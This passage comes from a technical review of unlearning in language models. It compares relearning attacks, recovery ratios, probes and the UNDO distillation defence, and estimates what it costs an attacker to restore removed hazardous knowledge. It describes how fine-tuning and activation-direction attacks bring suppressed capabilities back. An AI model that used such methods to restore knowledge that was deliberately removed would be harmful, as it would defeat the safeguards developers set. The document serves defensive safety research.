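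Subject and target can matter more than model size. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, withstood fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology papers. That is about 3,000 times as many tokens as the document-filtered billion-parameter model in *DETER* needed to reach parity on medicine. Extrapolating by model size from either experiment would not have predicted the other's result.

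Extrapolation can fail badly even within one experiment. In *DETER*, suppression raised the attack cost to 3.05 times that of document filtering at 113 million parameters and 4.07 times at 224 million. A power law through these two points predicts a ratio of about 8 at a billion parameters, but the measured ratio was 20, even though the researchers used a weaker setting at that size.

A ratio from a small model therefore shouldn't serve as a safety figure for a large one, since it could be wrong in either direction. It is probably too optimistic for RMU on an unfiltered model, and may be too pessimistic for suppression during pretraining. Small models are still useful for rejecting methods whose ratio is already low and falls with size. Scores taken before an attack can't replace measuring the ratio. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), larger models were better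 at reproducing the material word for word before unlearning, but models of every size scored in a similar range on word-for-word reproduction afterwards.

A developer can measure the recovery cost by attacking the large model directly, without extrapolation. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a 100,000th of the compute for its original training. Only the baseline cost has to be extrapolated from smaller models. The developer should measure it at several sizes, using both parity and a fixed level of ability as targets.

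## What the ratio shows about whether knowledge is gone

Researchers tend to infer that knowledge was suppressed if an unlearned model recovers it much faster than a never-exposed model learns it, and that it was removed if the two take about equally long. The first inference is much safer than the second, as a simplified calculation shows.

Suppose an attacker has to undo whatever the unlearning added to hide the knowledge, and then teach the model whatever it really lost. Let S be the cost of undoing the suppression, B the baseline cost, and k the share of the original learning that survives in the weights. If the costs simply add up, then

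recovery ratio = S/B + (1 − k).

Neither term can be negative, so a ratio of 0.05 means that at least 95% of the learning survived. A ratio of 0.9 is ambiguous. Only a tenth of the learning may have survived, or all of it may have survived but been suppressed, with the suppression taking 90% as much training to undo as learning from scratch. In practice the terms won't add up this neatly, but experiments show the same asymmetry.

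### Two students of one teacher

Lee and colleagues used their imitation experiment to test whether relearning speed depends on a model's weights or only on its behaviour. The teacher was the never-exposed model, which was competent in English but not Korean. One student was the original model, and the other had the same architecture but started from random weights. Both were trained on English and Korean text to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. The training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, and it fell close to zero for both students.

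Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the teacher and both students on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned about as slowly as the teacher. The gap appeared at every learning rate, and also in the arithmetic version, where the teacher had never seen multiplication or division.

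Both students had the same teacher and ended up with nearly the same outputs, so the difference in relearning speed must come from the weights they started with. The random student also shows that imitation training doesn't by itself make a model quick to learn Korean. A test based only on outputs on such text would have given the two students about the same score.

The weights may have kept something more general than Korean. The original language model had trained on twice as much text as the teacher, which could have made it a faster learner of anything. The arithmetic version makes this explanation less likely, because its original model and teacher both trained for 1,000 steps. That original model may still have kept general features that help with multiplication rather than the procedure itself, but an attacker benefits from either. Training a random student to copy the teacher may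 be a remedy, since the student in the experiment learned the teacher's behaviour without picking up the hidden capability.

### Recovery without the forgotten examples

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, fine-tuned unlearned image classifiers on the retain set alone, so the fine-tuning couldn't reteach the forgotten pictures. They compared the results with those of a model retrained without those pictures.

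Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. The forget set contained 500 atypical pictures of airplanes, which a model usually gets wrong unless it has trained on them. A retrained model recognises typical airplanes anyway, so testing on those would not show what an unlearned model has kept.

After unlearning, several models classified about half of the forget set correctly, close to the retrained model's score. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned them for ten passes over the retained pictures. Accuracy on the forget set rose to nearly 100% for three methods: circuit breaking, random relabelling, and SCRUB, which trains a model to produce different outputs on the forget set than it did before unlearning. The retrained model stayed at about 50%.

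The attack data contained none of the forgotten pictures, and the retrained model shows that a model doesn't learn them indirectly from the retained pictures, so the unlearned models must have kept information about them in their weights. If the target were 90%, for example, the recovery ratio would be zero, as with Deeb and Roger's held-out facts.

Siddiqui and colleagues found similar results when the 500 atypical pictures came from all ten classes. The retrained model did badly on the forgotten pictures even after the attacker added 100 others from the forget set, while many unlearned models again reached nearly 100%. Recovery was slightly weaker when the attacker used new pictures instead of the retained ones, so access to the developer's own training data seems to help them.

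The pattern held for a larger network and two other image collections. But these experiments concern individual pictures that a model had memorised, whereas knowledge of virology is spread across thousands of documents. They show that fine-tuning can bring back information that isn't in the fine-tuning data, but they don't show how often this happens with a broad capability.

### How far the weights have moved

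Some methods resisted the attack better than others, and Siddiqui and colleagues looked for a property of the weights that would predict which ones did. The best predictor was the L2 distance between the original and unlearned models (the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding weights). SCRUB, circuit breaking and random relabelling had barely changed the weights. Methods that fine-tune on the retain set while shrinking the weights had changed them more, and resisted the attack better.

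A second predictor was linear mode connectivity. To test it, one mixes the two models' weights in varying proportions,

θ(m) = (1 − m) × θ_original + m × θ_unlearned,

and measures the accuracy of each mixture as m goes from 0 to 1. If accuracy stays high all the way, the models are linearly connected. The original and retrained models were not connected in this way, since mixtures of the two did badly. SCRUB's unlearned model was connected to the original, which suggests that it was a slightly altered version of the same solution.

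Siddiqui and colleagues then designed methods to change these properties. One adds random noise to every weight and repairs the model by training on the retain set. Another trains on the retain set while directly maximising the distance from the original weights. Both were much more resistant than earlier methods. A third is designed to make mixtures of the original and unlearned models fail. It did so more effectively than the other methods, but moved the weights less and gave less protection. Distance from the original weights therefore predicted resistance better than connectivity did. Tampering Attack Resistance, the defence from Tamirisa and colleagues, added no protection in these experiments.

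The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test pictures, so general damage may explain part of their resistance. A large distance between the new weights and the original ones doesn't prove removal either. If someone reorders the hidden units in a layer and rearranges their connections to match, the weights may end up far from the originals, but the network computes exactly the same function and relearns at the same speed. An attack is therefore needed to confirm that a large distance reflects removal, though a small distance is still a useful warning that the original knowledge is probably easy to recover.

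### Changes inside the model

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* compares the activations of original, unlearned and relearned models. Its authors check whether the main direction of variation in each layer has changed, how far the centre of the activations has moved, and how similar the activations are overall. They also estimate how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. Mean PCA distance, their summary measure, averages the movement of the centre across all layers. (PCA, or principal component analysis, finds the directions along which data vary most.)

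In one experiment, researchers put Yi-6B through 100 successive rounds of gradient-ascent unlearning, then fine-tuned it on all the data it was supposed to forget. Before unlearning, the model had scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

| Learning rate during unlearning | Forget score after unlearning | Forget score after relearning | Retain score after relearning | PCA distance after unlearning | PCA distance after relearning |
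|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 65.2% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 133 | 105 |

One model recovered completely and the other hardly at all, although their forget scores of 9.1% and 0.0% both look like a collapse. The PCA distance distinguished them before any relearning. At the highest learning rate, the model also lost nearly everything it was supposed to keep. Recovery was certainly difficult, since the attack failed within its budget, but this doesn't show that a developer can remove one subject and leave the rest of the model intact.

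The method that came closest to selective removal in these experiments updates only the weights with the most influence on the forget set. It reduced the forget score to 37.8% and the retain score to 55.9%. Fine-tuning on retained data then raised the forget score only to 46.9%, recovering about a fifth of the loss. The paper calls this seemingly irreversible, and "seemingly" is necessary because these tests used retained or unrelated data, not the forget set.

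This model's PCA distance after unlearning was 11.8, almost the same as the 11.5 of the model that recovered completely after training on the forget set. The attack data may therefore explain the different outcomes better than anything inside the models. The paper limits its claim to a fixed budget and data source. Under those conditions, the distance can predict whether an attack will succeed, but there is no general threshold above which knowledge is gone.

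### Shallow and deep unlearning

A small change near the output layer can make an answer very improbable without altering the layers that store or process the underlying fact. Researchers often call this shallow unlearning. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, proposed a way to detect it by measuring how much each neuron, meaning a single number in a layer's activations, contributes to the correct answer:

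contribution = h × ∂P/∂h.

Here h is the neuron's activation, P is the probability of the correct answer, and the second factor is the rate at which P changes as h increases. A positive contribution supports the answer and a negative one opposes it. The support should shrink if unlearning erased the knowledge, but if unlearning only hid it, the support should remain and the opposition should grow.

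Yang and colleagues applied several common unlearning methods to a Llama model with three billion parameters, using facts about celebrities as the forget set. In most cases, neurons' negative contributions to the correct answer grew more than their positive contributions shrank, which suggests that the methods mainly suppressed the facts. The researchers call the neurons responsible for this suppression "spurious unlearning neurons". A neuron's contribution is only a local estimate of the effect of slightly changing its activation, so it can't prove that the neuron stores a fact, but retraining supports the explanation. Each model was fine-tuned on a tenth of the forget set and tested on other facts from that set. Accuracy rose from zero to 68% for the model unlearned with gradient ascent, and reached 53% for RMU and 48% for gradient difference.

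Some other recoveries in the paper are less convincing, because Yang and colleagues treat 33% as chance. Retraining on ordinary instructions left the Llama models between 13% and 33%, which may reflect no real recall. With their own method, which penalises growth in the opposing contributions, the corresponding model reached only 15% after training on a tenth of the forget set. Although 15% looks better than 68%, a model never exposed to the material would presumably score about 33%. A score well below chance suggests that the model was still avoiding the right answers, unless the test included only questions it had stopped answering correctly.

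This mechanism explains fast recovery, because an attacker only has to weaken a little opposition to restore the answer. It also raises a problem for the second inference, because a developer who keeps adding opposition may make recovery slower without removing the knowledge.

### Slow recovery with the knowledge intact

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, provide evidence that this can happen. They trained a small language model on an artificial grammar, which let them follow each rule separately. The grammar builds a sequence of 16 symbols in four levels of expansion. At each level, six pairs can stand for the same symbol. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only three of the six, without adding a penalty for using the other three.

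The model soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but it could still interpret them. When a deleted pair replaced an allowed pair with the same meaning, the activations hardly changed. A linear probe could identify the symbol behind a deleted pair, even though the researchers had fitted it only on allowed pairs. The model's ability to interpret deleted pairs faded only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

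Suppression and the loss of internal knowledge depend differently on the learning rate, η. Training suppresses the outputs by pushing them consistently in one direction, so the relevant weights move by about η × t after t steps. Internal knowledge is lost as random fluctuations in the updates degrade the activations. These fluctuations partly cancel out, so they move the weights by only about η × √t. Tripling the learning rate should therefore make suppression about 3 times faster and the loss of internal knowledge about 9 times faster, and the measured curves fit this prediction.

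Pulling the weights back toward their pretrained values preserved the internal knowledge, while shrinking them toward zero destroyed it sooner. These results support the link Siddiqui and colleagues found between weight movement and resistance.

Luo and colleagues also measured relearning time. They took copies of the model from different points in the fine-tuning and trained each one on the full grammar again until the deleted rules made up 45% of its output, compared with 50% in the full grammar. Relearning took longer for copies that had been fine-tuned longer, and this increase began while the linear probe could still read the deleted rules almost perfectly. Lost knowledge therefore can't explain all of the extra time, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the growing suppression that relearning had to undo.

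They compared these times with those of a network trained on the full grammar from random weights:

| State of the fine-tuned model | Lowest level of rules | Second and third levels | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output suppressed, internal knowledge intact | Slower than from random weights | Faster | Faster |
| Internal knowledge of deleted rules lost | Slower | Slower | Faster |

The lowest level is a counterexample to the second inference. The model took longer to relearn these rules than a random network took to learn them, but the probe could still read them. Anyone who saw only the relearning times would have concluded that the rules were gone.

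This comparison comes from a single training run and uses random weights as the baseline. A never-exposed model, trained only on the allowed rules, could behave differently. It would also have learned that the other rules never occur, so part of its training time would go into reversing that. This would lower the ratio for the lowest level, perhaps to about 1. At higher levels, the never-exposed model would already have learned much of the grammar's structure and might learn the missing rules quickly, which would raise the ratio.

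An experiment with real text fits the usual inference better. Luo and colleagues trained a model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French within 100 steps, and its internal processing of French deteriorated only after that. Retraining restored French immediately when done before the deterioration, but worked much less well afterwards. An English and Turkish version gave similar results. Slow recovery is therefore some evidence of lost knowledge, but suppression can also cause it.

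### When the ratio rises above 1

Removal alone can't push the ratio far above 1, because once the knowledge is completely gone, restoring it should take about as much training as learning it from scratch. A ratio well above 1 must have another cause, such as suppression that the attacker has to undo, damage that makes the model hard to train, or a poorly chosen baseline.

Some methods deliberately make a model harder to train. Tran and Woo repeatedly mix the trained weights with fresh random ones to raise the condition number, which is usually higher before training than after. The mixing may well erase knowledge, but it should also slow gradient descent, and relearning time alone can't show how much each effect contributes.

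A ratio above 1 can also have the opposite meaning. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, unlearned categories of images in models that generate pictures. They then fine-tuned each model on 20 examples from the forgotten category for 50 steps and computed

relative gain = |p(50) − p(0)| / |p_r(50) − p_r(0)|,

where p(t) is the share of generated pictures that belong to the forgotten category after t steps, and p_r(t) is the same share for a retrained model. This formula fixes the budget and compares gains. A value above 1 means that the unlearned model regained more than the retrained one, whereas a recovery ratio above 1 means that it took longer.

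The relative gain ranged from 0.000 to 0.315 for models that had unlearned the handwritten digit 1, and from 1.329 to 1.529 for models that had unlearned male faces. Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the models still contained information about the faces but had genuinely unlearned the digit. Their conclusion about the faces is plausible, but the one about the digit is too strong. Removal alone should give a relative gain of about 1, so a gain of 0.3 indicates that the models also resisted relearning. The value of 0.000 came from gradient ascent, which had completely ruined the model's pictures. Most of the other digit models still produced good pictures, so their resistance has some other cause, perhaps suppression.

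Each model generated 128 pictures per test, and the published ratios fit whole numbers of pictures, so they can be converted back to counts. In the digit test, the retrained model gained 111 pictures of a 1, while the unlearned models gained 29 to 35, except for the ruined one. In the face test, the retrained model gained 70 male faces and the unlearned models gained 93 to 107. The gap between the retrained and unlearned models is too large to be explained by chance in which 128 pictures were generated, although a second attack run might give different values. The differences among the unlearned digit models are small enough to be chance.

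The digit 1 makes up only about 11% of the original data, or 14 pictures in 128, and the original face model produced about 29% male faces, or 37 in 128. After 50 steps, every model except the ruined one was producing the forgotten category at well above its original share. The relative gain measures how strongly 20 examples pulled each model toward that category, but not which model returned to the original share first. Mandal and Gottwald would have needed to check the share at earlier steps to find that out.

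### Tests that separate the cases

A recovery ratio far below 1 is strong evidence of suppression if the never-exposed model is a fair match and was attacked just as carefully. Removal should produce a ratio near 1, but heavy suppression can also produce one. To tell removal from heavy suppression, an evaluator needs tests that don't depend on relearning speed.

A linear probe can detect knowledge in an unlearned model before any fine-tuning. The evidence is strongest if the researchers fit the probe without the forgotten material, as Luo and colleagues did, and if the same probe fails on a model that never saw that material. A probe's failure on the unlearned model is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, since probes can miss knowledge stored in the weights. Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts can detect some of the knowledge that probes miss.

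Several types of attack are needed because each can miss knowledge that another recovers. Siddiqui and colleagues could not restore the forgotten pictures by quantizing their image models (storing the weights with fewer digits), but fine-tuning on retained pictures did restore them. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* reports that quantization and worked examples in the prompt also failed on collapsed language models that fine-tuning could still repair.

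An evaluator should run each attack on the original model first. Mandal and Gottwald tried to tell from the model's loss whether a picture had been in the training data. For the digit 1, this attack did no better than chance even before unlearning, so its failure afterwards is not evidence of removal.

General damage requires a different control. The evaluator can teach the unlearned and never-exposed models a new subject that neither has seen. If the unlearned model is slow there too, some of its resistance comes from poor trainability. The table gives the results one would expect in each case:

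| Test | Light suppression | Heavy suppression | Removal | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery ratio | Far below 1 | Could be below or above 1 | About 1 | Often above 1 |
| Linear probe, compared with a never-exposed model | Often finds more | May find more | Finds no more | Usually finds no more |
| Held-out facts after training on others | Return quickly | Return if the attack is long enough | Do not return | May not return |
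| Speed on an unrelated new subject | Normal | Probably normal | Normal | Slow |

The difference between heavy suppression and removal matters even when both have a ratio of 1. Suppressed knowledge might still be recoverable by an attack that needs fewer resources than those already known, such as blocking a few directions in the activations, as Łucki and colleagues did. No such attack could work on a model whose weights no longer contain the knowledge.

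## What the developer pays to make recovery expensive

A developer can always retrain the model on filtered data, which leaves almost nothing for an attacker to recover. Any other method has to cost less than that to be worth using. A second ratio measures this:

developer's cost ratio = compute spent on removal / compute needed to retrain on filtered data.

Developers want this ratio to be low and the recovery ratio to be high. Ordinary unlearning takes very little compute. In the Korean experiment by Lee and colleagues, entropy maximisation needed about 400 Korean texts, no more than were processed in one pretraining step. But models unlearned this way recover the capability quickly, so Lee and colleagues looked for ways to use more compute to get closer to the resistance of a filtered model.

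### Copying the behaviour into fresh weights

Their first method, Unlearn-and-Distill, has two stages. The developer suppresses the capability with an ordinary unlearning method, then trains a second model, the student, to imitate the unlearned model, a process called distillation. The student has the same architecture as the unlearned model but starts from random weights. The experiment with the never-exposed teacher also trained a student by imitation.

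The student trains on the original pretraining text, including the Korean, and nobody has to label it. Entropy maximisation raised the teacher's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the 12.45 of a model that gives equal probability to each of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens. Its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. The student therefore learns English from a good teacher, but on Korean it learns to give every token nearly equal probability. It inherits no weights that once processed Korean.

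Lee and colleagues tried this with gradient difference, entropy maximisation and RMU. In each case the student relearned the capability much more slowly than its teacher did, and sometimes about as slowly as a filtered model. RMU did worst in the arithmetic experiment, where its teacher still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems and only 62% of addition and subtraction problems, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the entropy maximisation teacher. A poorly unlearned teacher can apparently pass on traces of the capability through its probabilities. The team saw the same problem in a small trial with children's stories, where a student easily relearned the stories about trees that its teacher had been made to unlearn.

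*bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a later personal post by one of the paper's authors, discusses why fresh weights help. It cites research on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data, but only if both started from the same weights. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) uses small auxiliary models to steer a model's outputs away from the forget set, then distils the result into the original model. This takes far less training than distilling into a fresh model, but the student begins with the weights that learned the material, as did the student that imitated the never-exposed model and quickly relearned Korean.

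Unlearn-and-Distill saves labelling but not compute. The student trained for as many steps as the original model. In the Korean experiment, that was about twice as many steps as the filtered model needed.

### Damage and repair

Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO) tries to reduce that bill by keeping part of the old weights. It has three steps.

1. The developer suppresses the capability, as before.
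2. The developer makes a damaged copy of the suppressed model, with weights

   θ_perturbed = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN.

N is a set of random weights of the kind used to start training, α sets how much of the old weights to replace, and β scales the noise.
3. The developer distils the suppressed model into the damaged copy until the copy regains at least 95% of its teacher's performance on the retain set or has gone through the pretraining data once.

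The copy is undamaged when α = 0 and is a fresh random model when α and β are both 1, so Unlearn-and-Distill is a special case of UNDO. In most of the experiments β was 0.1, which means that UNDO mostly shrinks the weights toward zero. For example, if a weight is 0.50, its random counterpart is 0.20, and α is 0.6, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212, of which the noise contributes only 0.012.

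Lee and colleagues found that α affected resistance much more than β did, and that less noise often worked as well as the full amount. The damage therefore seems to matter more than the randomness. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that shrinking weights toward zero destroys internal knowledge sooner.

### Robustness against compute

Each value of α gives one point on a graph with two axes:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearn) / (P_filter − P_unlearn),

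compute = S_UNDO / S_filter.

P is a model's performance on the forget domain after a relearning attack, and S is the number of training steps. A robustness of 0 means the UNDO model resisted the attack no better than its suppressed teacher, and 1 means it resisted as well as a filtered model. The second axis is the developer's compute ratio, measured in training steps.

In an invented example, the suppressed model gets 85% of multiplication and division problems right after the attack, the filtered model 50% and the UNDO model 64%. Robustness is (64 − 85) / (50 − 85) = 0.6. If the filtered model trained for 1,000 steps and the repair took 420, compute is 0.42. The developer gets 60% of the protection of filtering with 42% of the steps.

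Lee and colleagues tested eleven values of α from 0.1 to 0.8, with five random seeds. More damage made the models more resistant but also made the repair longer. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with compute, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. Multiplication and division needed an α of at least 0.55 for a meaningful gain. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model's robustness with 60 to 80% of the compute.

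It did so with labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. That figure may be a share of documents rather than tokens. The 400 Korean texts could have held up to 0.8 million tokens, or 0.04% of the two billion in pretraining, which is still very little to label.

At α = 0.6, UNDO also resisted relearning better after 500 steps than two other defences, sharpness-aware minimisation and RepNoise. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the outputs, and RepNoise scrambles activations on forget data.

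### Why the saving may be smaller

A count of steps omits the compute used by the teacher, which must also process the text at every step of distillation. This adds about 2 FLOP per parameter per token to the usual 6, so if the steps are equally large, 60 to 80% of the steps means 80 to 107% of the compute. That is the case in the arithmetic experiment, where each step processed the same number of texts in distillation as in pretraining. In the Korean experiment, the published settings give 240 texts per step of distillation and 400 per step of pretraining. Adjusting for both the teacher and the smaller steps would turn 60 to 80% into 48 to 64%.

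The stopping rule also favours UNDO. An UNDO model can stop training once it reaches 95% of the teacher's retained performance, and the teacher may already perform worse than the original model. In arithmetic, entropy maximisation reduced accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%, so an UNDO model could stop at 75.5%, 12 points below the original. The filtered model trained to the end of its run.

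Training brings diminishing gains, so the filtered model would also have come within 5% of its final loss well before the end. If its loss followed a power law, it would have reached that point after about 38% of its compute with an exponent of 0.05, or about 61% with an exponent of 0.1. The true exponent for these models is unknown, but a filtered run stopped at the same standard might have used no more compute than UNDO, at least before counting labelling. A fairer denominator would be the number of steps the filtered run took to match the UNDO model's retained performance.

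The ratio also applies only if the developer has already trained the unfiltered model. A developer who hasn't started yet would have to train that model and then run UNDO, so filtering the data from the start would take less compute. UNDO makes more sense when the developer discovers the dangerous capability late or can't label the data.

### A model with two billion parameters

The language and arithmetic models were small enough to pretrain for the experiment. Lee and colleagues also applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, and tested the result on the biology and computer security questions from WMDP. The table shows the three experiments at the settings used to compare UNDO with other defences.

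| | Korean | Multiplication and division | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 million | 300 million | About 2 billion |
| Tokens in original pretraining | 2 billion | 100 million | 2 trillion |
| Damage (α) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Data for repair, as a share of pretraining data | About 35% | About 20% | 0.015% |

UNDO made both entropy maximisation and RMU more resistant on WMDP, but it lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 4.88% on average. Other defences offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability, so UNDO no longer had the clear advantage it had shown on the smaller models.

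Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used only 300 million tokens, and their test of stronger damage supports this. The original model scored 0.55 on MMLU. After the same kind of repair, the score was 0.49 with α = 0.25, 0.37 with α = 0.35, and 0.25 with α = 0.6, the setting that had worked well on the small models. MMLU questions have four options, so a score of 0.25 is no better than guessing.

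If Gemma needed the same share of its pretraining data as the small models did, the repair would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, or 1,300 to 2,300 times as many as it got. Lee and colleagues expect AI companies to have enough compute for this and better data than the team, which had to use public text instead of Google's original collection. A large model might need a smaller share than the small models did, but we can't tell from the Gemma experiment because it never reached a full repair at high α.

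Many companies already distil large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. For them, the extra cost could be little more than that of unlearning the teacher first. They would still have to protect the teacher, whose weights contain the suppressed capability, and test the student with relearning attacks.

### Would a classifier do as well?

When the team presented the work on a research forum, a critic liked the idea but found the results for UNDO disappointing. The hope had been for near-perfect robustness with about 1% of pretraining compute, but reaching even 50% robustness took about 30% of the compute of training from scratch. The team agreed that this was a lot of compute, but replied that developers previously had no way to choose a point between ordinary unlearning and full retraining.

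They also cautioned against reading too much into the exact percentages. A full distillation took about as much compute as pretraining, which surprised them too, and one participant had expected it to take about a tenth as much. They suggested that the models may have been undertrained, making the original run unusually short, or that a poor setting may have slowed the distillation. Either explanation would mean that UNDO needs less compute relative to pretraining than the percentages suggest.

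The critic also objected to using an unlearned model as the teacher. In the critic's view, RMU in effect makes a model produce noise when text looks harmful and otherwise leaves its predictions alone, so distilling that model is much like filtering with a hidden classifier. A developer could instead label a small amount of data, train an actual classifier on it, and distil the original model, skipping the harmful tokens or replacing them with noise.

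The authors replied that unlearning had needed very few labels. This doesn't really answer the objection, because the critic's classifier would also learn from a small labelled sample and then label the rest automatically. It could also use little compute. A classifier with a hundredth of the model's parameters would add about 0.3% to training compute, whereas a full-sized teacher adds about a third.

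Their stronger argument was that a teacher's predictions can reveal more than the text does. Suppose a company has data centres in two cities and the developer wants the model to forget one of them. A harmless sentence naming the other city passes the filter, but where the name appears, a teacher that can name both cities will give both names a high probability, and the student will learn both. In preliminary trials, filtering the text before distillation failed with children's stories but worked for English and Korean, where the wanted and unwanted material have less in common. This argument counts against distilling from a teacher that still shows the capability, but not against using the classifier to filter the data for ordinary pretraining.

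The authors also pointed out that a developer can test and adjust an unlearned teacher before distilling it, whereas the effects of a filter become clear only after the training run. The critic doubted that such tests would be very informative, because a model can refuse to help with a weapon and still make useful predictions on the relevant pretraining text, and the student learns from those predictions. Checking the predictions as well would be more informative, but only about as informative as checking what a classifier detects. Nobody in the exchange had distilled from an RMU model and from a classifier's output and then attacked both students, an experiment that would settle this. The critic conceded that a light version of UNDO, at perhaps 10% of full compute, could be a useful trial before a company commits to a full distillation.

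### A strong attack with a short budget

The UNDO paper finally argues that its test understates UNDO's robustness because the attack is so strong. The attacker trains for 500 steps and uses the best of nine learning rates (though the paper lists ten). Even a model never exposed to multiplication and division reaches 50% accuracy on them under this attack.

That is a good reason not to read the raw scores as signs of hidden knowledge. It is a weaker defence of the figure the critic complained about, because the robustness scale already accounts for the never-exposed model. If that model reaches 50% accuracy, an UNDO model that also reaches 50% has a robustness of 1. The critic's 50% meant halfway along this scale.

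The attack is also short compared with the original training. The Korean attack uses about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the billion used in the original Korean training. The arithmetic attack uses about 2 million tokens, but three-quarters of them are English, which leaves about half a million for multiplication and division.

Robustness is therefore measured after a fixed amount of retraining, and a score of 1 does not imply a recovery ratio of 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an UNDO model and a filtered model have the same Korean loss after 8 million tokens. The attacker keeps training until each model regains the original loss of 3.47, which takes 40 million tokens for the UNDO model and 200 million for the filtered one. The robustness at 8 million tokens is 1, but the recovery ratio is 0.2. This could happen if UNDO left some of the deeper structure for Korean in place, and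 that structure helped only after the model had relearned the basics.

Lee and colleagues evaluated their models every five steps during the attack, so their data could give a recovery ratio for any target that both models reached within 500 steps. Higher targets would require a longer attack. That would matter most at intermediate values of α, where a large part of the old weights survives.

### Cheaper defences

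*Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* argues that anyone is unlikely to find a robust method that needs little compute. Capabilities share weights in a network, so removing one means rebuilding weights that many others use, and the compute required should grow with the amount of structure that has to change. The post argues that robust unlearning requires enough damage to the model, although damage alone doesn't guarantee it. The amount needed probably depends on the model's size, how long it trained and which capability the developer wants to remove. The post presents this as a personal view, and the experiments behind it tested only a few methods on small models.

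*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) nearly reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. The attack usually reversed the unlearning that took place after the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, but the unlearning before that point held. On this evidence, a developer should avoid damaging the model at all.

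The two results may be compatible. When ordinary unlearning disrupts a model, an attacker's fine-tuning repairs the disruption and may bring back the capability along with everything else. UNDO does far more damage, but the developer repairs it before release, using a teacher that doesn't show the capability. The 50 runs also all used the same attack, and the history of TAR suggests that testing against one attack is not enough.

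Some newer defences have been tested on larger models than UNDO has, though against much weaker attacks. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds a defence called BECON to negative preference optimisation, which trains a model to avoid the answers in the forget set, and tests the combination on Zephyr-7B. After the attacker fine-tuned on 60 samples from the forget set, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose to 63% with negative preference optimisation alone, but was 36% with BECON added.

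Even at 2,048 tokens each, 60 samples would total only about 123,000 tokens per pass, compared with 8 million in the Korean attack on UNDO. To place BECON on UNDO's robustness scale, researchers would also need the score of a filtered seven-billion-parameter model after the same attack, and training that model would take the compute that lighter defences are meant to save.

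## From a ratio to an attacker's budget

To tell whether an attacker could afford an attack, we have to multiply the recovery ratio by the cost of the training run it is measured against. If an attack takes 1% of the compute of a training run that cost $1 million, the attacker pays $10,000. If the run cost $100 million, the same 1% is $1 million, which is too much for most individuals but not for a large company or a government.

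These percentages are shares of the cost of a whole training run. A recovery ratio of 0.01 usually comes to far less money than 1% of a training run, because its denominator, the cost of learning the capability from scratch, is much smaller.

### What the compute costs

O'Brien and colleagues describe their hardware in enough detail to allow a rough cost estimate. A fine-tuning attack on their models took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $100. Pretraining one model took about 15,600 GPU-hours on similar chips, which would cost about $47,000 at the same price.

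The attack used 0.055% as many tokens as pretraining but 0.22% as many GPU-hours, presumably because a short job on two GPUs runs less efficiently than a long one on 128. Estimating the attacker's cost from FLOP alone would have understated it by a factor of four.

The $47,000 is also the most that any defence of such a model could force an attacker to spend. If recovery cost more than that, it would be cheaper to train an unfiltered copy from scratch.

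For a larger model, suppose that one with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs three billion tokens to learn a subject it has never seen. That was the rough guess for the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, and a larger model might need more or less. With the same rent and the same efficiency as in those experiments, the costs are:

| What the attacker does | GPU-hours | Cost |
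|---|---|---|
| Restores the subject, recovery ratio 0.05 | 170 | $500 |
| Restores the subject, recovery ratio 1 | 3,400 | $10,000 |
| Trains the whole model from scratch | 4.3 million | $13 million |

On these assumptions, complete removal makes the attack 20 times as expensive, but the compute still costs less than a thousandth as much as the original run. An unlearning method can therefore achieve a perfect recovery ratio and still leave an attack that a determined individual could pay for.

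### Data, skill and failed attempts

Compute may be an attacker's smallest expense. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the code and expertise to run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker's data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time.

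The $200,000 is probably too high an estimate for one subject, since it covers several subjects and writing the test questions. The biology papers came from PubMed, and researchers can apply for access to the collection. But WMDP is a fairly harmless stand-in for truly dangerous material, which would be harder to collect. Nobody knows how much an attack improves with more effort on the data.

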